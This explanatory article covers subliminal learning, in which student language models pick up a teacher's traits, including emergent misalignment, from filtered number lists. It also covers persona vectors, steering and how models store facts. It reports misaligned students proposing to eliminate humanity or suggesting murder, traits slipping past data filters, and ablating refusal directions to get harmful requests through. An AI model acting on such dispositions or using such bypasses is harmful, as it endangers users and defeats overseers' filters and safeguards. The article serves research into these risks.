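# Persona directions, factual storage and what passes between language models through unrelated data

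## Hidden transfer between models and the argument from geometry

In subliminal learning, a language model acquires a trait of another model by training on text that the other model wrote, even though the text is unrelated to the trait. Researchers call the model that writes the text the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. The text, often only lists of numbers, is the transfer data. In the best-known demonstration, a teacher instructed to love owls writes only numbers, and after training on them the student names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

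Developers often train new models on the output of existing ones, and they may filter that output to keep bad behaviour out. A trait that leaves no readable mark in the text would get through such a filter. It is also unclear how a list of numbers can carry a liking for owls. One geometric explanation is that such traits amount to a few simple shifts in a model's internal state, whereas facts are stored in a more scattered form that number lists cannot convey.

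### What happens inside a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a few digits. For any sequence of tokens the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these scores into next-token probabilities. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, its probability is

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

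where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

A language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Zur, Loftus and colleagues point out in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that a model instructed to love owls and asked for its favourite animal still gives small probabilities to irrelevant tokens, including numbers. Some of those probabilities are higher than they would be without the instruction.

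A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which number in the billions in the models discussed here and stay the same from one prompt to the next. The model computes activations afresh for each prompt. At each token position it keeps a list of a few thousand activations, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its own result to it, so the stream is a running sum of vectors (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*).

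The model is a stack of transformer blocks, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the computation at the end of a question can use the words at its start. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a large weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Many researchers think MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

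A list of $d$ activations is also a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. This is activation space, and it is where the geometry comes in. A steering vector is a fixed vector $v$ that an experimenter adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. As Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, write the operation, the activations $h$ at every token position and in a chosen set of layers become

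$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When moving along some direction makes a character trait such as malice or flattery stronger, and moving the other way makes it weaker, that direction is a persona direction.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and distillation

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The data are $N$ pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and a completion $z_i$, and training adjusts the weights so that the completions become more probable. What the student's training minimises, in the account of Morgulis and Hewitt, is the average negative log-probability of the completions, or

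$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(z_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training may change. Nothing in this expression refers to owls. If the completions are number lists, the only thing that training rewards is better prediction of number lists.

In full fine-tuning, $\theta$ includes every weight. Most experiments on subliminal learning use a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix alone and trains a small addition to it. In the notation of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the new matrix is

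$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen original, with $d$ rows and $\tilde d$ columns. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $\tilde d$ columns, so the product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$. The user chooses the constant $\alpha$, which scales the addition and is different from the steering strength above. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $\tilde d$. For a square matrix 4,000 wide, a rank of 8 means 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. Across all inputs, the addition can then shift the matrix's output along at most eight independent directions. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open-weight models, according to Nief and colleagues.

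Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The student can train on the tokens the teacher sampled or, in logit distillation, on the probabilities from which the teacher sampled them. Suppose that at some point in a list the teacher gives the digit 7 a probability of 3 per cent, but would give it 2 per cent without the owl instruction. One sampled list doesn't reveal this difference. Thousands of lists reveal it faintly through the frequency of sevens, while a logit-distilled student receives the teacher's probabilities directly at every step. Zur and colleagues suspect that a dataset of around 30,000 examples is large enough to leak these probabilities through frequencies alone.

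Amjith and colleagues report that subliminal learning occurs under both methods. Experiments differ in how they apply logit distillation. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) train the student on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, after removing any that could reveal the trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) train the student to match the teacher's distribution over only the first complete item, such as one number, after each prompt.

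### One run from start to finish

The experiment begins with a single model, for example Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The teacher is this model with a system prompt, an instruction placed before every input. The prompt says that the model loves owls and thinks about them all the time, that owls are its favourite animal, and that its answers should be full of that love.

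The teacher then gets thousands of requests to continue a list of numbers. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher receives the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 with a request for up to ten more values of at most three digits. Its reply starts with 654, 823, 571. The experimenters discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, keep only lists of positive integers below 1,000 with a consistent separator, and collect 30,000 of them for each animal. Nief and colleagues use 10,000.

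The student starts as a copy of the same original model, without the owl prompt, and trains on the surviving lists. It therefore learns to produce without the prompt what the teacher produced with it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) classifies this as a special case of context distillation, an established technique for training a prompt's effect into a model's weights. This case is unusual because the training queries are unrelated to the prompt's content.

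Finally, the experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal. Nief and colleagues use 50 different prompts, sample 100 answers to each, and count how often the target animal appears. Feng and colleagues add everyday requests, such as writing a short story, because the direct question can miss the effect. Many of their students answer "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, but mention their animal in other responses. The experimenters also train a control student on numbers that the same model generated without the owl prompt, because training on number lists might by itself change a model's answers about animals. Morgulis and Hewitt count a trait as transferred only if the student shows it more than both the original model and the control.

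The teacher in this procedure can get its trait from fine-tuning or a steering vector instead of a prompt. As Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the transfer data can be computer code or written-out reasoning. However, number lists gave the strongest effect in the first study.

### What the first study found

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the starting model, students of the owl teacher chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for students of a neutral teacher, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. The results for open-weight models were less consistent. Nief and colleagues credit the study with successful transfer for four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix), while Zur and colleagues, reading its results for Qwen, count seven successes among 18 animals, including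 the bear. The two groups presumably used different criteria for success, but by either count the preferences for most of the animals did not transfer.

Cloud and colleagues also tried malicious teachers. Dubiński and colleagues describe these as malicious in the style of emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave across unrelated topics. The teachers again wrote numbers, and the experimenters removed those with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) followed the same approach in *Subliminal Corruption* and also removed 187, 13, 420 and 69. Even so, students of the misaligned teachers gave unethical and dangerous answers more often. One proposed to end suffering by eliminating humanity, and another suggested murder to a user who complained about her husband. Despite these striking examples,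 Morgulis and Hewitt call the misalignment that transfers this way diffuse and modest, meaning that the student becomes somewhat worse in general without developing a specific tendency.

The numbers may not have been truly unrelated to the traits. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that meaningful references had survived the filter. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at telling which trait they go with. Hadley and Gultepe mention that in the first study, shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect. If certain telltale numbers alone caused the effect, their order should matter less.

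The effect also depended on how closely the two models were related. Dubiński and colleagues report that the liking for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Separately fine-tuned versions of one base model were similar enough for the transfer to work. The first study also tested small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and there too the transfer required identical starting weights. Cloud told Scientific American that a student that moves towards its teacher in one respect gets pulled towards it in others, as when someone tugs one string in a web of pins and strings. The pull goes the right way only if both models' webs have the same layout. Hadley and Gultepe similarly argue that the link between owls and particular numbers is an accident of one network's weights, so a student with other weights cannot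 connect the numbers to owls.

Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models, and Hu and colleagues report that stronger transfer is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of ordinary questions. However, the data in that setting seem to keep faint readable traces of the trait.

### Dispositions, facts and capabilities

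A preference for owls and a malicious manner are both dispositions, or tendencies to respond in a certain way across many prompts. A student model that prefers owls names them when asked for its favourite animal, but it may also put one in a story, and the preference is not tied to any single prompt.

A fact here means a specific association that the model can recall when asked, such as that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Knowing this matters for questions about Curie and perhaps a few about Warsaw, but for almost no other prompts.

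A capability is the ability to do a task correctly. Dubiński and colleagues use letter counting, in which the model sees a string of 11 to 13 English words and must report how often a given letter occurs in it. The right number depends on the words in the prompt, so the model has to carry out a procedure and can't rely on a preferred answer or a single stored association.

Some cases fall between these categories. One target that Morgulis and Hewitt tried to transfer is the false sentence "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". It has the form of a fact, since it links a person to a company, but they scored it by the probability that the student assigns to that sentence after a set of evaluation prompts. The score could rise because the student now associates Obama with Apple, which would be a new (and wrong) fact. It could also rise because the student has become more likely to produce those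 words whatever the question, which would be a disposition.

### The argument in three premises

The geometric explanation runs as follows.

1. The traits that transfer are a few directions in activation space.
2. Facts are spread over many weights in MLP layers.
3. Unrelated data can carry a few directions but not a spread-out change.

Therefore dispositions transfer easily and facts do not.

The first premise rests on the claim by Blank and colleagues that a single steering vector mediates most of subliminal learning. They argue that the owl prompt acts on the teacher much as a fixed vector would, and that training on the teacher's numbers installs a similar vector in the student. The premise extends this claim from the animal preferences in their main experiments to transferable traits in general.

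The second premise draws on separate research into where models store knowledge. Vir and Bhatnagar cite work by Kevin Meng and colleagues for the view that transformers store factual knowledge in specific layers. The premise also includes the claim that a fact is a pattern across many weights within those layers, rather than a single direction that someone could add or remove, and that this pattern takes effect when the relevant name or topic appears in the prompt.

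The third premise joins the two and rests on a rough argument about which changes in the teacher affect its number lists. If the owl prompt makes a constant change, shifting the teacher's activations by about the same vector on every input, it shifts them on number requests too. Each list then bears a slight trace of that vector, and the traces add up over thousands of lists. Now suppose the teacher differs from the student only in storing Paris as Curie's birthplace. This change is input-dependent, meaning that it acts only on certain prompts, and a request to continue 192, 437, 362 is not one of them. The weights that store the false birthplace would have little influence on the numbers, so the student would have little from which to reconstruct those weights.

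The argument concludes that dispositions transfer much more readily than facts, which allows that a fact might occasionally transfer too. It doesn't cover capabilities. To predict from it how readily letter counting would transfer, one would first have to know whether learning to count letters changes a model along a few directions or across many weights.

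## Character traits as directions in activation space

Researchers can test the first premise on a single model, without a student model or transfer data. They look for a direction in activation space associated with a trait such as malice or flattery, shift the model's activations along it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

If adding a direction to a model's activations makes the model malicious, the direction can cause the trait. Other directions might cause it too, and this one might not contain the whole trait, in which case removing it would leave some of the malice. The geometric explanation of subliminal learning can hold even if several directions cause the trait, but a few directions must contain most of it. Otherwise, a student that picked up only those directions would acquire only a small part of the teacher's trait.

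### Extracting a persona direction

The usual way to find a trait's direction is to take the model's average activation when it shows the trait and subtract its average when it doesn't. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), their procedure needs only a trait's name and a short description.

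A strong language model turns a description of the trait into pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. For an "evil" vector, for example, *Steering at the Source* (2026) pairs an instruction to give malicious responses that focus on harming people with an instruction to give ethical responses that serve human wellbeing. The target model then answers the same questions under both prompts, and a judge model scores the answers. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen and colleagues here, uses five versions of each prompt and 20 questions. It keeps an answer only if the judge gives it at least 50 out of 100 for the trait and at least 50 for coherence.

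The experimenters record the activations for each remaining answer and average them over its tokens. The persona vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two group means,

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} - \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)},$$

where $S^+$ is the set of answers with the trait, $S^-$ the set without it, and $a_\ell^{(i)}$ the average activation for answer $i$. Because both groups answer the same questions, most of what is peculiar to a single question cancels out. Chen and colleagues chose the layer whose vector had the strongest effect on behaviour. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracted a vector for altruism from Qwen2.5-7B, settled on layer 20 of 28.

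This subtraction yields exactly one vector however complicated the trait is, even if the model doesn't represent the trait as a single direction. The vector's existence therefore proves little until someone intervenes on it.

### Measuring, adding and removing

Suppose activation space had only two dimensions, and the averages with and without malice were $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The persona vector is then $v = (2, 0)$, and the vector of length one in the same direction is $\hat v = (1, 0)$. To measure how malicious some activation $h$ is, one projects it onto this direction:

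$$p = \langle h, \hat v \rangle.$$

For $h = (0.5, 4)$ the projection is 0.5. Steering with strength $\alpha = 1$ adds $v$ and gives $(2.5, 4)$. Removing the direction, which researchers call ablation, means subtracting whatever component $h$ has along it,

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, \hat v \rangle \hat v,$$

which gives $(0, 4)$. Steering with a negative $\alpha$ can also weaken a trait, but it moves every activation by the same amount and may overshoot. Ablation always sets the component to zero.

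Steering works well for several traits. Lambert explains that steering with an evil vector makes the model's advice slightly less ethical at a strength of 0.5, leads it to suggest manipulation and harmful actions at 1.5, and makes it produce extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. Chen and colleagues found similar gradations for flattery and making things up. The projection of the activation at a prompt's last token onto a trait's vector also predicts how strongly the model will show that trait in its answer.

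Persona vectors can also reduce unwanted changes during fine-tuning. If experimenters add the persona vector for malice to a model's activations while it trains on data that would normally make it more malicious, the model doesn't have to shift as far in that direction to fit the data, so it changes less. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning moves a model along directions similar to those found with contrasting prompts.

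*PERSONA* (2026) extends the method to the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology, with one vector for each end of each dimension. Lambert reports that for nine of the ten vectors, the measured trait rose almost linearly with steering strength. Steering one trait had a negligible effect on the others. Cosine similarity, the usual measure for comparing such vectors, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" had a cosine similarity of −0.84, and vectors for different dimensions were close to perpendicular.

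### Emergent misalignment as a direction

In these experiments, researchers asked the model to be evil or outgoing and then measured the result. Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the training data cover one narrow topic and contain no instructions to be malicious in general.

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found a direction for emergent misalignment by subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on its harmless answers from its average on its harmful ones. They also used the direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. Li, Dai and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that models trained on different harmful datasets yielded very similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. By comparison, two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space rarely have a cosine similarity more than about 0.03 from zero.

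The similarity may extend to the parts of the model that write to this direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each of 368 attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside each attention layer, they copied the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five by this measure in all three models. When they replaced the output of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's output, the share of misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 per cent in the medical model, from 51 to 13 per cent in the financial model and from 42 to 11 per cent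 in the sports model. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

The behavioural test used only nine prompts. All the answers that defined the three directions came from the medical model, which could make the directions look more alike than they are. Haseeb and Tahir also warn that such a direction may partly encode the content or style of the answers.

Li and colleagues found much less agreement between directions from less similar training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Format explains some of the difference. When they rewrote the bad medical advice as programming tasks and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on it, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the original advice.

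They then tried ablation on the Olmo model that had trained on medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the share of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the share to 15.3 per cent, which is surprising because the two directions are almost perpendicular. The medical model's activations along the insecure-code direction seem to have been limiting its misalignment.

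The misalignment also varies across prompts. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, Li and colleagues compared the harmfulness of answers to 822 prompts with each prompt's distance from the training data in the original model's activation space. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This correlation was calculated on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so it is presumably weaker for individual prompts. In the advice datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

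Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment therefore differs from a general evil persona. When they simply prompted four models to be evil, the average correlation with distance almost vanished. But the models differed widely. In Olmo, the correlation was about as strong with an evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). Their evidence that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the prompt is stronger than their evidence that no persona is involved. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared the activation shifts themselves and found moderate to high overlap between those on training prompts and those on unrelated evaluation prompts, so part of the change is common to both.

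Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found no common direction in a different kind of misalignment. They trained models on advice that is acceptable in one setting and harmful in another. For instance, a model that has learned to select farm animals by sex may select job applicants the same way. Misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29–51 per cent, depending on the model, but results on general tests of misalignment hardly changed. They extracted a direction for each of three such failures (in gender equality, privacy and physical safety). Steering the original model with any one of these directions produced misaligned answers, but the three directions were nearly perpendicular.

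These results rule out the idea that a single "evil" direction produces every harmful answer. They are a weaker challenge to the geometric explanation, because it concerns broad dispositions and Bakman and colleagues' models had acquired narrow habits. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on emergent misalignment itself. It found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures, and it traced one apparently instant cure to a difference in the length of the training responses.

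### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did not assume in advance that there would be a single direction. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed collection. Each member of the collection, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space. Researchers work out what a latent represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

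The autoencoder had 2.1 million latents for the middle layer of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and on insecure code. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned behaviour, and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of these latents and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

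The most powerful of the ten latents is active on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers capped the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent. The latent's activity also separated every aligned model in their experiments from every misaligned one. It rose when only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, a level at which their behavioural test detected no misalignment.

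Most of the other latents concern sarcasm, satire or fiction, and they have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire led it to make false statements. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, which no single latent reproduced. For instance, models trained on blatantly wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and had more activity in a latent for sarcasm in fiction.

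Wang and colleagues' list of ten directions out of 2.1 million is consistent with the premise that a trait is a few directions, although they chose where to cut off the list. The results are less consistent with the idea that a single direction accounts for all misalignment.

They could also explain why so little training can change so much. During pretraining, a model reads about many kinds of characters and may learn to represent them. If so, fine-tuning on bad advice only has to make an existing character more active, which also brings out behaviour that wasn't in the new data. In support of this, Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer and never sees an example of the misbehaviour. If a score is enough to bring out a persona, the faint statistical traces in a set of number lists might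 be too.

### Other routes to the same behaviour

A direction that successfully steers a trait may not be the only one that does. The clearest evidence comes from refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues identified a direction that influences refusal, and the title of their paper describes refusal as mediated by a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for other directions, requiring that ablating one barely affect how the model represents the others, and found several. Intervening on these got harmful requests past the model far more often than intervening on random vectors, although each additional direction was less effective than the last.

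Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument that steering can never single out one direction. For small strengths, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the logits by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \alpha J v,$$

where the matrix $J$ records how much each logit responds to a small change in each activation. If there is another vector $v_0$ to which the logits do not respond at all, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ produce the same output. Adding any multiple of $v_0$ would do so too, which makes the number of equivalent steering vectors infinite. The weak point is that $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. To be truly invisible, $v_0$ would have to leave the logits unchanged for every prompt, and the proof treats $J$ as if it were always the same.

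Their experiments covered five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made almost no difference to the measured trait. But each random vector had a length of one, so if the steering vector was much longer, the addition hardly changed its direction. In another test they extracted a second vector for each trait by a different method. The cosine between the two vectors in each pair ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but both vectors led to similar trait scores. That could mean quite different directions steer equally well, or that neither vector had much effect at the strength they used. The second explanation seems more likely for the pair at −0.54, since vectors that point in partly opposite directions would probably push the trait opposite ways.

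Lambert describes a method by Ye and colleagues that brings out a persona without adding a vector. It switches off the weights least relevant to the persona, up to 60 per cent of the connections in a layer, and leaves the rest unchanged. This complicates comparisons between a teacher's vector and its student's, such as those by Blank and colleagues, because two models could share a trait even if their vectors point in different directions.

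### How many dimensions characters need

The most extensive map of characters so far is in *The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including consultants, pirates, ghosts and hives. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, answering 240 questions under each of five system prompts. Lu and colleagues discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play. This gave them between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

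They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Although the activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, 4 components accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the characters in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The leading component is much the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts lie towards one end, and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The models' default assistant persona lies close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore define an Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all the role vectors. They repeated the analysis on Gemma's base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, and found nearly identical components,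 so much of this structure seems to come from pretraining. Wang and colleagues suspected the same of their personas.

Smaller studies also find that traits overlap. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) computed the effective rank of eight persona vectors, which ranged from 1.85 to 3.74 across models. The effective rank would be 8 if all directions mattered equally and would approach 1 if one dominated.

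Even if a small space can represent many characters, a single trait can take several forms. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted evil responses into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, attacks in response to a challenge, harm out of moral conviction, and cruelty for pleasure. As pretraining went on, the evil vector changed direction and cruelty for pleasure became more common, so vectors from different stages correspond to different versions of evil. Flattery is even less uniform. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that examples of flattery fell into two distant clusters in two Llama models. Simple classifiers trained to detect flattery from activations in one cluster did poorly in the other.

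*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) broke persona vectors down with a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers two models at once. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any persona vector, and the evil vector combined features for violence, manipulation and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Evil can still be a single direction, because a sum of vectors is itself a vector. But since that direction combines several features, another model might acquire the manipulation without the violence.

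### Side effects and missing parts

Steering along a direction that combines several traits can change more than the experimenter wants. When Lu and colleagues steered models moderately away from the assistant end of the axis, the models became more likely to adopt other identities. Qwen's responses in the role of an economist included a claim to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, theatrical prose and could lower the quality of the output.

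To limit such effects, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model has drifted too far from its usual character. With $v$ now standing for the Assistant Axis at length one and $\tau$ for a threshold, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

If the projection is at or above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the rule adds enough of $v$ to bring the projection up to $\tau$. Lu and colleagues tested the rule on prompts designed to make Qwen and Llama harmful by giving them a bad persona. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

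The remaining 40 per cent show that the axis doesn't capture everything that makes a persona harmful. In another experiment, Qwen received a harmful request after playing a role. It gave more harmful answers after playing a demon than after playing an angel, although the two lie about equally far from the assistant on the axis. Fine-tuning also instils character traits more effectively than steering, according to Lambert, so a steering vector presumably misses something that training on examples provides.

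Averaging imposes a more basic limit. Each role vector averages over up to 1,200 answers to 240 questions, so whatever a character does only in response to a particular question largely disappears. The low dimension that Lu and colleagues found therefore describes the part of a character that stays constant from prompt to prompt. They also think it likely that a straight line is too simple a model of the assistant persona, and that some of the persona is in the weights without showing up explicitly in the activations.

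## How language models store and recall facts

The second premise of the geometric explanation is that a fact is spread across many weights in the MLP layers, with no single direction containing it. Researchers studied this question mostly between 2020 and 2024, using models that are small by current standards. Their results support the idea that MLP layers matter for facts, but a single fact can occupy a surprisingly small part of those layers.

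### An MLP layer as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read the two matrices of an MLP layer and the nonlinear function between them. Let $x$ be the vector at some token position, $f$ the nonlinear function, $k_i$ the $i$-th row of the first matrix and $v_i$ the $i$-th row of the second. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

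$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each $k_i$ is a key and $v_i$ is its value. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points the same way as the key, so each key detects some pattern in the text. In the model studied, $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. If an input matches only two keys, with strengths 3 and 0.5, the layer adds $3v_1 + 0.5v_2$ to the residual stream.

To find out what the keys detect, Geva and colleagues picked 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best. Graduate students who read these texts found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in layer 13 responded to text that ends partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly detected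 surface features, such as a particular last word.

The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next token in its key's best-matching text in up to 3.5 per cent of cases. This is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but leaves most values unexplained. A typical input also activated 10 to 50 per cent of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every individual value. The layer's output is therefore usually a blend of hundreds of memories. Researchers still use this account of MLP layers, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

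In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the few memories that matter most for a given fact. They call each coefficient $f(x \cdot k_i)$ a neuron. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, using 27,738 facts such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They raised each neuron from zero to its normal value in small steps and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact.

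This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000 in the model. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their selection threshold until the average lay between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average. When they changed the neurons' values to alter a fact, the new answer ranked first in 34 per cent of cases.

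The neurons were also selective. Their average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both parts of the fact, with the answer blanked out, compared with 0.019 on texts chosen only for mentioning the subject and −0.018 on random texts. At least in BERT, a stored fact seems to have little effect on text about something else.

### From the Eiffel Tower to Paris

To complete the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", a language model has to combine the subject (the tower) with the relation (being in a city). Two studies describe in some detail how GPT-style models, which write text from left to right, do this.

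The first is the work that Vir and Bhatnagar cite for the view that facts have a specific location. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times. The first run is normal, and the experimenters save all the activations. In the second run they add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about and usually answers wrongly. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenters put back one saved activation vector $h$. If $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the correct answer $o$ with noise, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ is its probability with noise and the restored vector, then the effect of $h$ is

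$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o).$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention output recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

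In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) then traced how the information moves through the model. They used the same GPT-2 model and the larger GPT-J, with about 1,200 facts that each model recalled correctly, and divided recall into three steps.

In the first step, the early MLP layers add information about the subject at its last token. For "Iron Man", the vector there became associated with tokens such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The experimenters measured this by listing the 50 tokens most strongly associated with the vector and counting how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to almost half in the upper layers. Cancelling the output of the early MLP layers at that token in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88 per cent, whereas cancelling attention reduced it by less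 than 30 per cent. By the end of this step, the vector for the Eiffel Tower would presumably contain Paris along with much else about the tower.

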